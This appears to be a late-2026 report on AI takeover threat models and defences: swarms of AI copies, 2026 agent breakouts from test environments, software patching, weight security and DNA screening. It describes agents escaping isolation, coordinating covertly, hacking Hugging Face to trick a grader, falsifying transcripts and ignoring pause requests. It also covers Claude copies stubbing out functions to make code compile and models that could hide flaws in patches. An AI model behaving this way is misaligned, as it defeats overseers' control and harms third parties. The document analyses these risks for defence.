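Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people or inventing new science, because there could be so many of them. Training an advanced model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever has just trained one has the machines to run an enormous number of copies. In his example, training takes 10³⁰ operations, and a copy with roughly human abilities uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that went into training would then run one copy for

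10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it would run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more machines and look for ways to run more copies on each machine, until there were billions of them.

These numbers are illustrative. Karnofsky took them from a forecast of how much computing human-level AI would need, and assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036. One reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that a system that had proved itself would attract at least as much money again, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. The argument does not depend on the full 300 million, since a hundredth of that would still be three million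 skilled workers who could all be working on the same plan.

Because people could still switch off the data centres, Karnofsky expects the AIs to look for a headquarters, meaning property where they can run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might buy it for them, or a government might agree to protect it. The AIs might also falsify what a company sees of its own computers, so that the computers seem to be doing ordinary work while serving as the headquarters. Most of the AIs would behave well until they were ready.

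He also considers a careful world that runs only a few human-level AIs. That leaves a lot of computing power for an escaped AI to rent or break into. It could start with a few copies and a few human allies and grow from there. To an outsider, the operation might look like a group of people renting servers to trade shares.

Hardening would work much better against a single escaped AI than against a large population of AIs. Suppose the escaped AI gets control of a thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. By Karnofsky's figures, it could run 10,000 copies of itself, as many workers as a large company has. It would need 30 million such chips to run 300 million copies, and somebody would probably notice before it got close to that many. It can grow only by renting, buying, stealing or recruiting, and defenders can interfere with each. But if companies have put 300 million copies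 to work, the AIs already have computers and money. Defenders then have to stop them from conspiring, acquiring a safe base, and gaining control of weapons.

So many AIs might not work together. Another of Karnofsky's readers suggested that even slightly different goals might break up their cooperation. Karnofsky said he had no clear answer, but thought cooperation reasonably likely if developers had made all the AIs in similar ways. He also expected some warning signs, though not necessarily enough, since people in civil wars can go from peace to fighting very quickly. The reader pointed out that humanity might rally just as quickly, because almost everyone would share an interest in winning, unlike in a civil war.

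### Inventions nobody has foreseen

An older argument about AI takeover, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, depends on superhuman ability. In it, an AI improves its own design, manipulates people at will, breaks into software everywhere, and develops cheap, quickly built weapons that no army can resist. The weapons might use molecular machines or a principle that no human scientist has thought of.

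Hardening can address Karnofsky's scenario because the scenario relies on methods that people already understand. Defenders know roughly how someone breaks into a network, launders money or bribes an official, even if they don't always prevent it. They can't design a defense against a weapon they don't understand, but they can control some of the things an inventor needs, such as laboratories, materials and time for experiments. If the AI has to order parts from twenty suppliers and build several prototypes that fail, defenders have a chance to notice, but they have almost none if it can go from theory to a finished weapon in a few weeks inside a laboratory whose owners trust it.

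The case for hardening therefore depends on how much of invention can be done by thinking alone. If new technology always takes long and visible trial and error, defences around the shared needs could hold against quite capable AIs. But if a sufficiently intelligent AI can skip most of the experiments, the takeover threshold is the level of intelligence at which it can do so, and better locks and air filters will not raise that threshold much.

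### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents put some real defences through an unplanned test. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and mostly isolated from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

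Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had test questions that were impossible to answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that marked the test worked, so that they could trick it. The researchers found that the agents already had a general way to produce answers, although Fortune (2026) had earlier described them as looking for answers. The agents were trying to stop the marker from detecting that they had cheated, but according to OpenAI, its version of the marker didn't check for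 cheating.

The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show how long it took people to understand what was going on.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; the repairs happen to clear the board |
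| 8 July | With tests running again, agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began and nearly eight weeks after its own staff first saw agents on the internet. The staff who saw this in May had plenty of evidence, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Hugging Face, the victim, acted faster. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI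 learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

The agents' burst of activity against Hugging Face also ended mainly for reasons other than a defender's actions. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the agents' failure to find anything useful, and partly to many of their runs having ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. Agents that controlled their own computers would not have had that limit on their runs. Other agents in the incident turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July, the day of the alert.

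#### How close was this to a takeover attempt?

The agents had some of what a hostile AI would need. They had time, computers that OpenAI was paying for, and hundreds of other agents to help them. But they had no money, no human allies, and no way to threaten anyone. Wijk and colleagues found no plan to gain power over people in the reasoning they examined. According to Fortune, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, thought the main lesson was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

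The agents' cooperation is more worrying than their aim. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. Some took risks with their own tests to help the others. Agents can therefore already coordinate in the way Carlsmith fears, at a small scale, even when their developers have tried to separate them. But OpenAI also describes agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause.

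The agents also tried to alter the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries. These falsifications were small and aimed at the automatic marker rather than at people. But engineers trying to learn from a failed attempt at alignment would rely on the same kind of record.

This evidence is limited because the investigators covered mostly 7 to 13 July and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that its usual safeguards for public products would have detected the behaviour. That may be true, but it does little to solve the problem that hardening is meant to address, because a developer's newest and least understood model is likely to be unreleased. Axios' *AI's agent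 containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improved.

### Other breaches, and what the tests found

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations, as Mousicos reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (2026). TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by a manager at a security company, distinguishes agents that broke out of isolation from agents whose testers told them they were in a simulation but had left a route to the internet open by mistake. An agent of the second kind may have been working on the false premise that its target was simulated. The intrusion is the same for the victim in both cases, so a hardened network has to stop both.

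Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases from July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left their test environments and reached outside organisations. Cross also cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent doing research had hacked an Australian national healthcare database (ITPro, *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*). Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* mentions an unsanctioned attempt by Google's Gemini agents to hack a non-profit organisation, though it gives few details. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly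 copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

These incidents show that capable agents can break into the live systems of real companies when nobody has told them to, though none has been shown to be an attempt at takeover. On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest on its scale. That rating covers what the model can do, not whether it would try to take over.

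An AI trying to survive on its own would also have to keep running after people discovered it, and the evidence on whether it could is thinner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against efforts to find and remove it. It expected this to change substantially within months. The companies had let METR see their best internal models, though any of them could have quietly withdrawn from the exercise.

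Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence for it was real but of limited quality, not that the risk was small. They found only two studies on whether AIs can replicate by themselves, and these pointed in opposite directions. They also complained that none of the studies provided much evidence about behaviour outside artificial tests. The July attack partly fills that gap for intrusion, since Hugging Face's systems were real, but it provides little evidence about replication, because OpenAI had supplied the computers the agents ran on.

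Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar behaviour might be able to take over the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked machines. By November the idea was familiar enough that people suspected AI in ordinary breakdowns. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence lay behind outages at Microsoft, the aviation authority and JPMorgan Chase, though he also said he was 98 per cent certain that they were not cyberattacks. The explanations so far are a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug. Anyone watching for a rogue AI will have to rule out many failures like these quickly, because a real rogue AI would be spreading in the meantime.

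## Can the world's software be made secure enough?

A rogue AI can spread only to machines it can get into. If the software on those machines had far fewer security flaws, an AI that escaped from a laboratory would have fewer places to hide and less to threaten people with. In 2026 the leading AI companies gave the maintainers of important software access to their strongest hacking models, so there are now some results to compare with the theory.

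### Why software may come to favour the defender

A security fault, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do things its owner doesn't want. A program that nobody changes contains a limited number of these mistakes, and each good fix removes one permanently. Copying a fix takes almost no effort, so an afternoon's work by one engineer can protect a billion phones.

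A company can also search its own software for flaws before attackers do. It can scan new code before it goes on sale, using source code and tests that an outsider may not have. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, see a precedent in fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs to other software until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found faults on a scale that no person could match. Attackers can download them as easily as anyone, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders had better access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

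A program's owner has to find almost all of its exploitable faults to make it much safer. Suppose a program has 100 such faults and the owner finds and fixes 95. If an attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining five, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent.

In practice the two searches are not independent. An attacker who uses the same model as the owner, or a weaker one, will mostly find faults that the owner has already fixed. The owner could then be fairly safe even with faults left in the program, as long as nobody attacks it with a better model. The owner would lose this safety if a rogue AI more capable than the owner's model attacked the program.

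Faults are also finite only in code that doesn't change. Programmers change most important software every week, and AIs now write much of the new code. The number of faults falls only if owners fix them faster than they add new ones.

### Why it may not

A fix protects only the machines that have it installed. Suppose that each month, 30 per cent of the machines still lacking a fix receive it. About 34 per cent are still exposed after three months and 1.4 per cent after a year, or 14,000 out of a million. An attacker targeting one particular bank may find that it has already updated, but a rogue AI that needs any few thousand machines can use those still without the fix. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to the ratings firm Moody's, flaws that attackers are already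 exploiting typically take three months to patch.

Many firms run old versions of software because an upgrade might break something else. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a programme in which IBM and Red Hat found more than 400 unknown faults in widely used Java code and rewrote each fix for the older versions their customers still use. Firms outside the programme have to wait for the public release. IBM and Red Hat did not name the affected code or say how serious the faults were, so outsiders can't judge how much the programme achieved.

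Some faults are in the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two ways of making ordinary processors leak data between programs that should be isolated from each other. Software companies issued workarounds, some of which slowed machines down, but nobody could change the circuits in chips already in use.

An attacker with a valid password doesn't need a software fault. Anthropic describes a case in which a criminal took over a bank customer's email account, made fake phone calls and tried to have $1.5 million wired out. The bank stopped the transfer with help from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time. So AI can help against this kind of attack too, but it has to catch each attempt, whereas fixing a fault stops every attempt that depends on it.

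### Finding and patching faults with AI

An AI system searches code for possible faults, writes an input that should trigger the fault it suspects, and runs the program to check. It then drafts a fix and checks that the input no longer triggers the fault and that the program still passes its tests.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended with a final in August 2025. The organisers planted 70 faults in 54 million lines of real C and Java code. Seven teams entered systems that ran for about 143 hours without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted faults (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), at an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA has also published higher figures of 86 and 68 per cent. These fit the same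 54 and 43 faults divided by 63, the number of challenges reported by ARPA-H, DARPA's partner agency for health research.

The systems also found 18 faults that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. They patched 11 of the Java faults and none of the C ones. The sample is small, but the result is worrying because operating systems and industrial equipment depend heavily on C.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, which could be a patch, proof that a fault was real, or a verdict on someone else's report. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted faults they patched. That is still cheap, though it excludes the cost of the two years the teams spent building their systems. DARPA then offered bonuses for work on real software, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 more faults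 by March 2026.

#### Early access for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it was not willing to release to the public, so they could search their own software for faults before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious faults in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 faults in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The partners found at least 129,000 verified faults from April to July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. These totals count faults found and come from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners.

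Figures on fixes are better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. Anthropic scans this software and reports the flaws it finds to each project's maintainers. The Atlantic Council described Anthropic's public dashboard in June, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

| | June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible faults found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
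| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers are patching a larger share of the reports than before, but the number of unpatched reports has tripled. Since June, maintainers have averaged somewhat over 100 patches a month. At that rate, they would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

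In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time allowed for a fix before a fault is made public. Anthropic was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them. And maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason is weaker now, because even if all 629 patches were for faults reported by June, only about 39 per cent of those faults would have been fixed by November.

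VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm, counted only 217 faults marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Neither side has explained the gap between 217 and the dashboard's 629. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) had complained in June that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

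People also dispute how many of the reports are right. Outside security firms have confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. But the maintainer of curl, a tool that fetches data over the internet, rejected 19 of the 34 Anthropic reports he reviewed and confirmed only six, all of low severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The two results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic has been sending unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them, and its 94.2 per cent includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Even so, bad reports take up time that maintainers are short of.

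OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, launched in May (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI reported in June that its scanning tool had examined more than 30,000 codebases (OpenAI, *Daybreak*, 2026). People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged at least 500,000 others to be fixed. The 70,000 figure is safer to rely on. OpenAI did not say how serious the findings were or how many there were in total, so readers cannot work out what share remains unfixed.

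The owners in these programmes have paid staff to fix their code. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning product for companies, customers patched over 2,100 faults, more than three times what open-source maintainers managed in seven months of Glasswing. OpenAI cites research that in 94 per cent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 per cent of the year's new code. Its Patch the Planet scheme therefore pays security experts to check findings and prepare patches before maintainers see them. The first five-day sprint uncovered hundreds of issues, and maintainers accepted dozens of patches. More schemes like this could shrink the backlog quickly, because the projects are short of skilled people and AI companies can afford to pay for them.

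### Rewriting code in safer languages

Writing software in a memory-safe language prevents a whole class of faults that would otherwise have to be patched one at a time. In C, a program can write past the end of the space set aside for data, or keep using memory after giving it up, and an attacker can often exploit either mistake to take control. Rust, the best-known memory-safe alternative to C, checks for the first mistake while the program runs, and its compiler rejects code that might make the second.

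Anthropic's dashboard gives an idea of how many vulnerabilities this would remove. Of the 95 published entries it lists from the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, 65 are memory errors of these kinds. These are not a random sample of software faults, but the share is close to the roughly 70 per cent that Microsoft and Google have each reported for serious faults in their own products.

The other entries include some of the worst faults. One in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Another, in the publishing software Ghost, let strangers read a site's database. Rust would not have prevented either fault. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published faults he traced to Anthropic, including the one in Ghost.

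#### What it cost to port Bun

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it to Rust in 11 days in May, using an unreleased Claude model. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source.

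Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The copies overwrote each other's work, and when told to make the code compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. He changed the instructions after each problem and continued until the new version passed every test.

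Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. If each cost $250,000, the total would be $750,000, and they could not have improved anything else that year. At 31 cents a line, translating all 54 million lines from the AI Cyber Challenge final would cost about $17 million.

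That figure is probably too low. The $165,000 doesn't cover the 11 rounds of security review that Sumner's team did afterwards. A commenter in the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* objected that the result was still Zig written in Rust's syntax, and that turning it into good Rust would cost more. About 4 per cent of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries. Memory errors can remain in both. Anthropic's list includes a memory error in Firecracker, a Rust program that keeps cloud customers' workloads apart.

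The port also introduced 19 known faults, which have since been fixed. One of them made it possible to reach an old mistake that could have caused the program to write past the end of a list. Rust crashed the program before that write could corrupt memory.

### Why hospitals and power grids are harder

Sumner owned Bun's code and had a test suite that made over a million checks on each version. The suite was written in a different language from the program, so he could run the same tests on the old and new versions. He could also give the new version to volunteers first and fix the problems they reported.

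A hospital, by contrast, buys scanners, infusion pumps and record systems from dozens of suppliers and usually doesn't have their source code. Some of the suppliers have gone out of business. If regulators approved a device with its present software, a new version may need fresh approval. A useful test would have to cover the machine as well as the program, including what a pump does when a sensor fails, and engineers may never have written all of that down. They also can't experiment on a pump that a patient is using or a substation that is supplying a town.

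Mistakes are also more harmful there, because a crash could stop medical treatment or cut off electricity. At Bun's rate of 19 known faults per 535,496 lines, translating 54 million lines would introduce about 1,900 faults. Engineers can design equipment to fail safely, but they have to understand and redesign the system first, which takes far longer than translating it.

Money is the other problem. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba expects large companies to pay for their own protection, but less wealthy organisations to struggle to deploy AI defences in time. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and want public money for testing them. Replacing the oldest equipment, or keeping it off the internet behind a small and well-tested gateway, may often be more realistic than repairing its software.

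Defenders have a reasonable chance of denying a rogue AI computing power, because most of the chips that can run a very capable model are in data centres whose owners have money and good engineers. Hospitals and power grids can't run many copies of an AI, but a rogue AI could threaten them to gain power over governments. Current efforts do much more to deny it computing power than to protect hospitals and grids.

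### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification aims to show that a program works on all inputs, while testing can only show that it works on the inputs somebody tried. Engineers write a precise specification of what the program should do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code always meets the specification. Another program checks each step of the proof.

The standard example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls programs' access to memory and devices. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. The proof covers about 8,700 lines of C and shows that, under stated assumptions, the kernel always follows its specification. This rules out memory errors, crashes and many faults that no memory-safe language would catch. Later proofs showed that the kernel can keep programs isolated from one another. In a DARPA project in the 2010s,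 engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter around seL4, and attackers who already controlled one part of the system could not reach the flight controls.

The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If the processor doesn't behave as its manual says, for example, the proof no longer applies to the machine. The specification may also leave something out, such as the secrets that a program's running time can reveal. And the proof covers only the kernel. A badly written banking program running on seL4 can still let attackers steal customers' money, although the fault need not spread to other programs.

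The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof itself and the rest into reusable tools and methods. At the proof's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying Bun would take nearly 700 person-years. Because verification takes so much work, engineers have so far verified small, critical components rather than whole systems.

AI might greatly lower the cost of formal verification, which suits untrusted AI unusually well because the program that checks a proof can be small and accepts or rejects the proof regardless of who wrote it. Even a misaligned AI could therefore do most of the work. People would still have to read the specification very carefully, because a clever AI could prove that a program meets a specification with a hole in it.

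### Protecting the weights

A trained model's parameters, or weights, need special protection. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and an AI has to copy its own weights to escape. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy institute RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker |
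|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

To reach the higher levels, a company has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, screen its staff, and run the models on hardware that keeps data encrypted even while in use. RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, which would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

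The size of a model's weights helps the defender. Suppose a model occupies a terabyte, and the company builds its data centre so that no more than 100 kilobytes a second can leave. Copying the whole model would take 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. The text a model writes for its users is tiny by comparison, though a company with millions of users would need a higher limit or many separate sites. Hardware that the AI can't reconfigure has to enforce the limit.

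RAND's levels describe human attackers, and a rogue AI would start from a better position than most of them. It already runs on the computers that hold its weights, and it may have passwords and write code for the company's internal systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. A company could therefore be at SL4 against foreign spies but much less secure against its own model. Protecting the weights also doesn't stop an AI from misusing its developer's computers without leaving them.

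### Tools that help both sides

A model that can find a software fault and prove it is real can do most of an attacker's work. The specialised security model that OpenAI released to vetted defenders in June scored 85.6 per cent at reproducing known faults, compared with 81.8 per cent for the company's general-purpose GPT-5.5. At turning known faults into working attacks, it scored 39.5 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for GPT-5.5. Developers can't give defenders a model that reproduces faults without also giving them much of the ability to build attacks, because defenders need to demonstrate a fault to know that it matters.

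Early access is meant to solve this by giving defenders a head start. Anthropic began with about 50 organisations, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. In October the company moved to three tiers of access, with the strictest vetting for those who test things like power grids and flight systems. The head start lasts only from when a capability first appears at a leading laboratory until it becomes widely available, a period some writers call the adaptation window. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and openly available ones at a few months at most. If faults typically take three months to patch even when attackers are exploiting them, defenders could need the whole window to patch the faults they found in its first week.

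The backlog is itself a danger during that time. VulnCheck warned that other people using AI would rediscover many of the faults on Anthropic's list, and that some would exploit them before Anthropic reported them. In November Garrity probably misread a jump in findings marked "duplicate", from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that others were finding the faults first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a fault that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck's warning is still sensible. Few attacks are known so far, but that is only mildly reassuring, since victims often take a long time to notice an intrusion.

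Restricting the tools more tightly also hurts defenders. In June the American government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, and Anthropic cut off access for all its customers, including careful defenders.

The model that searches for faults may also be misaligned. MIRI argues that any AI able to secure the whole internet would be dangerous. Even a weaker model could do harm by reporting 99 faults, withholding the hundredth, and hiding a new one in a patch that overworked maintainers approve. Defenders can have models from different companies search the same code and review each other's patches. If one model hides a tenth of the faults and a second, independent model finds 80 per cent of those, only 2 per cent of all the faults stay hidden. But the second search adds nothing if both models miss the same faults or have agreed on which ones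 to leave out.

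## Can engineered pandemics and attacks on physical systems be withstood?

Developing a vaccine takes much longer than patching software. Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Defenders against an engineered pandemic therefore need several barriers. They can try to stop anyone from making the pathogen, detect an outbreak early, slow its spread, and then vaccinate and treat people.

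### Screening DNA orders

A person who wants to build a virus from its published genome usually needs a company to make the DNA, or a benchtop machine that prints it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. They compare the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, look into the customer, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. An AI might design a pathogen entirely on a computer, but the DNA still has to be physically made, and someone the AI doesn't control can inspect it at that stage.

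One careless supplier can fill a dangerous order that all the others would refuse, and about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, beyond the reach of American or European rules. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. It calls for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both targets were only just met, and the second applied to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would still have a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 chance of getting through. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep bad actors from finding out which suppliers are lax. That should work better against a lone criminal than against an AI that can study every supplier.

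#### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026, the United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers who take federal life-sciences money must now buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Benchtop machines must run only jobs that approved software has authorised, except for some limited offline use. One researcher's breach can count against a whole institution, which may lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, though NIST's part depends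 on money that Congress may not provide.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. Two bills in Congress would cover the remaining suppliers, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June asking for compulsory screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, gives the reactions of several biosecurity researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT was glad that the government had begun to act, but thought the 50-nucleotide minimum left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only to newly sold machines, so the many already in laboratories could still be misused. She also warned that people can alter pathogens without ordering a whole genome, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

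The EU has no binding rules of this kind yet. The proposed Biotech Act would introduce screening and reporting duties that also cover benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. By June 2026, ministers had agreed a position only on a companion directive about modified microbes and organs (ESWI, *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*, 2026). Britain relies on voluntary guidance, although ministers were considering a law in August (The Star, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, 2026). American rules may spread without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt them to keep their American customers.

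#### Can AI disguise a dangerous sequence?

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, so a harmful protein with an unfamiliar sequence might get past it. In a small trial in 2023, researchers used AI to rewrite the sequence for a toxin and sent the results to four DNA companies. Virtually all the rewritten sequences passed screening, The Tech (2025) reported. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) then tested the screening tools on a much larger scale in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* and confirmed that the tools could not reliably detect such proteins. They developed an update with the tools' makers and distributed it before publishing. The updated tools caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work like the natural protein.

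This was a computer study, and the researchers did not show that any of the variants would be dangerous. If 1,000 promising variants each had a 3 per cent chance of passing screening, about 30 would get through, but an attacker wouldn't know which of those worked, and the 970 or so refusals should alert somebody. The study is a good example of defenders finding and fixing a weakness before attackers use it. They will have to keep doing this as design tools improve. MIRI doubts that blocking particular routes, such as DNA orders, would stop a superintelligence.

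### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

Someone who has the DNA still has to do difficult laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do it. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that modelled producing a virus from a known sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the ordinary internet. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

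Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

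So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists, but poor evidence that they gave no help. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

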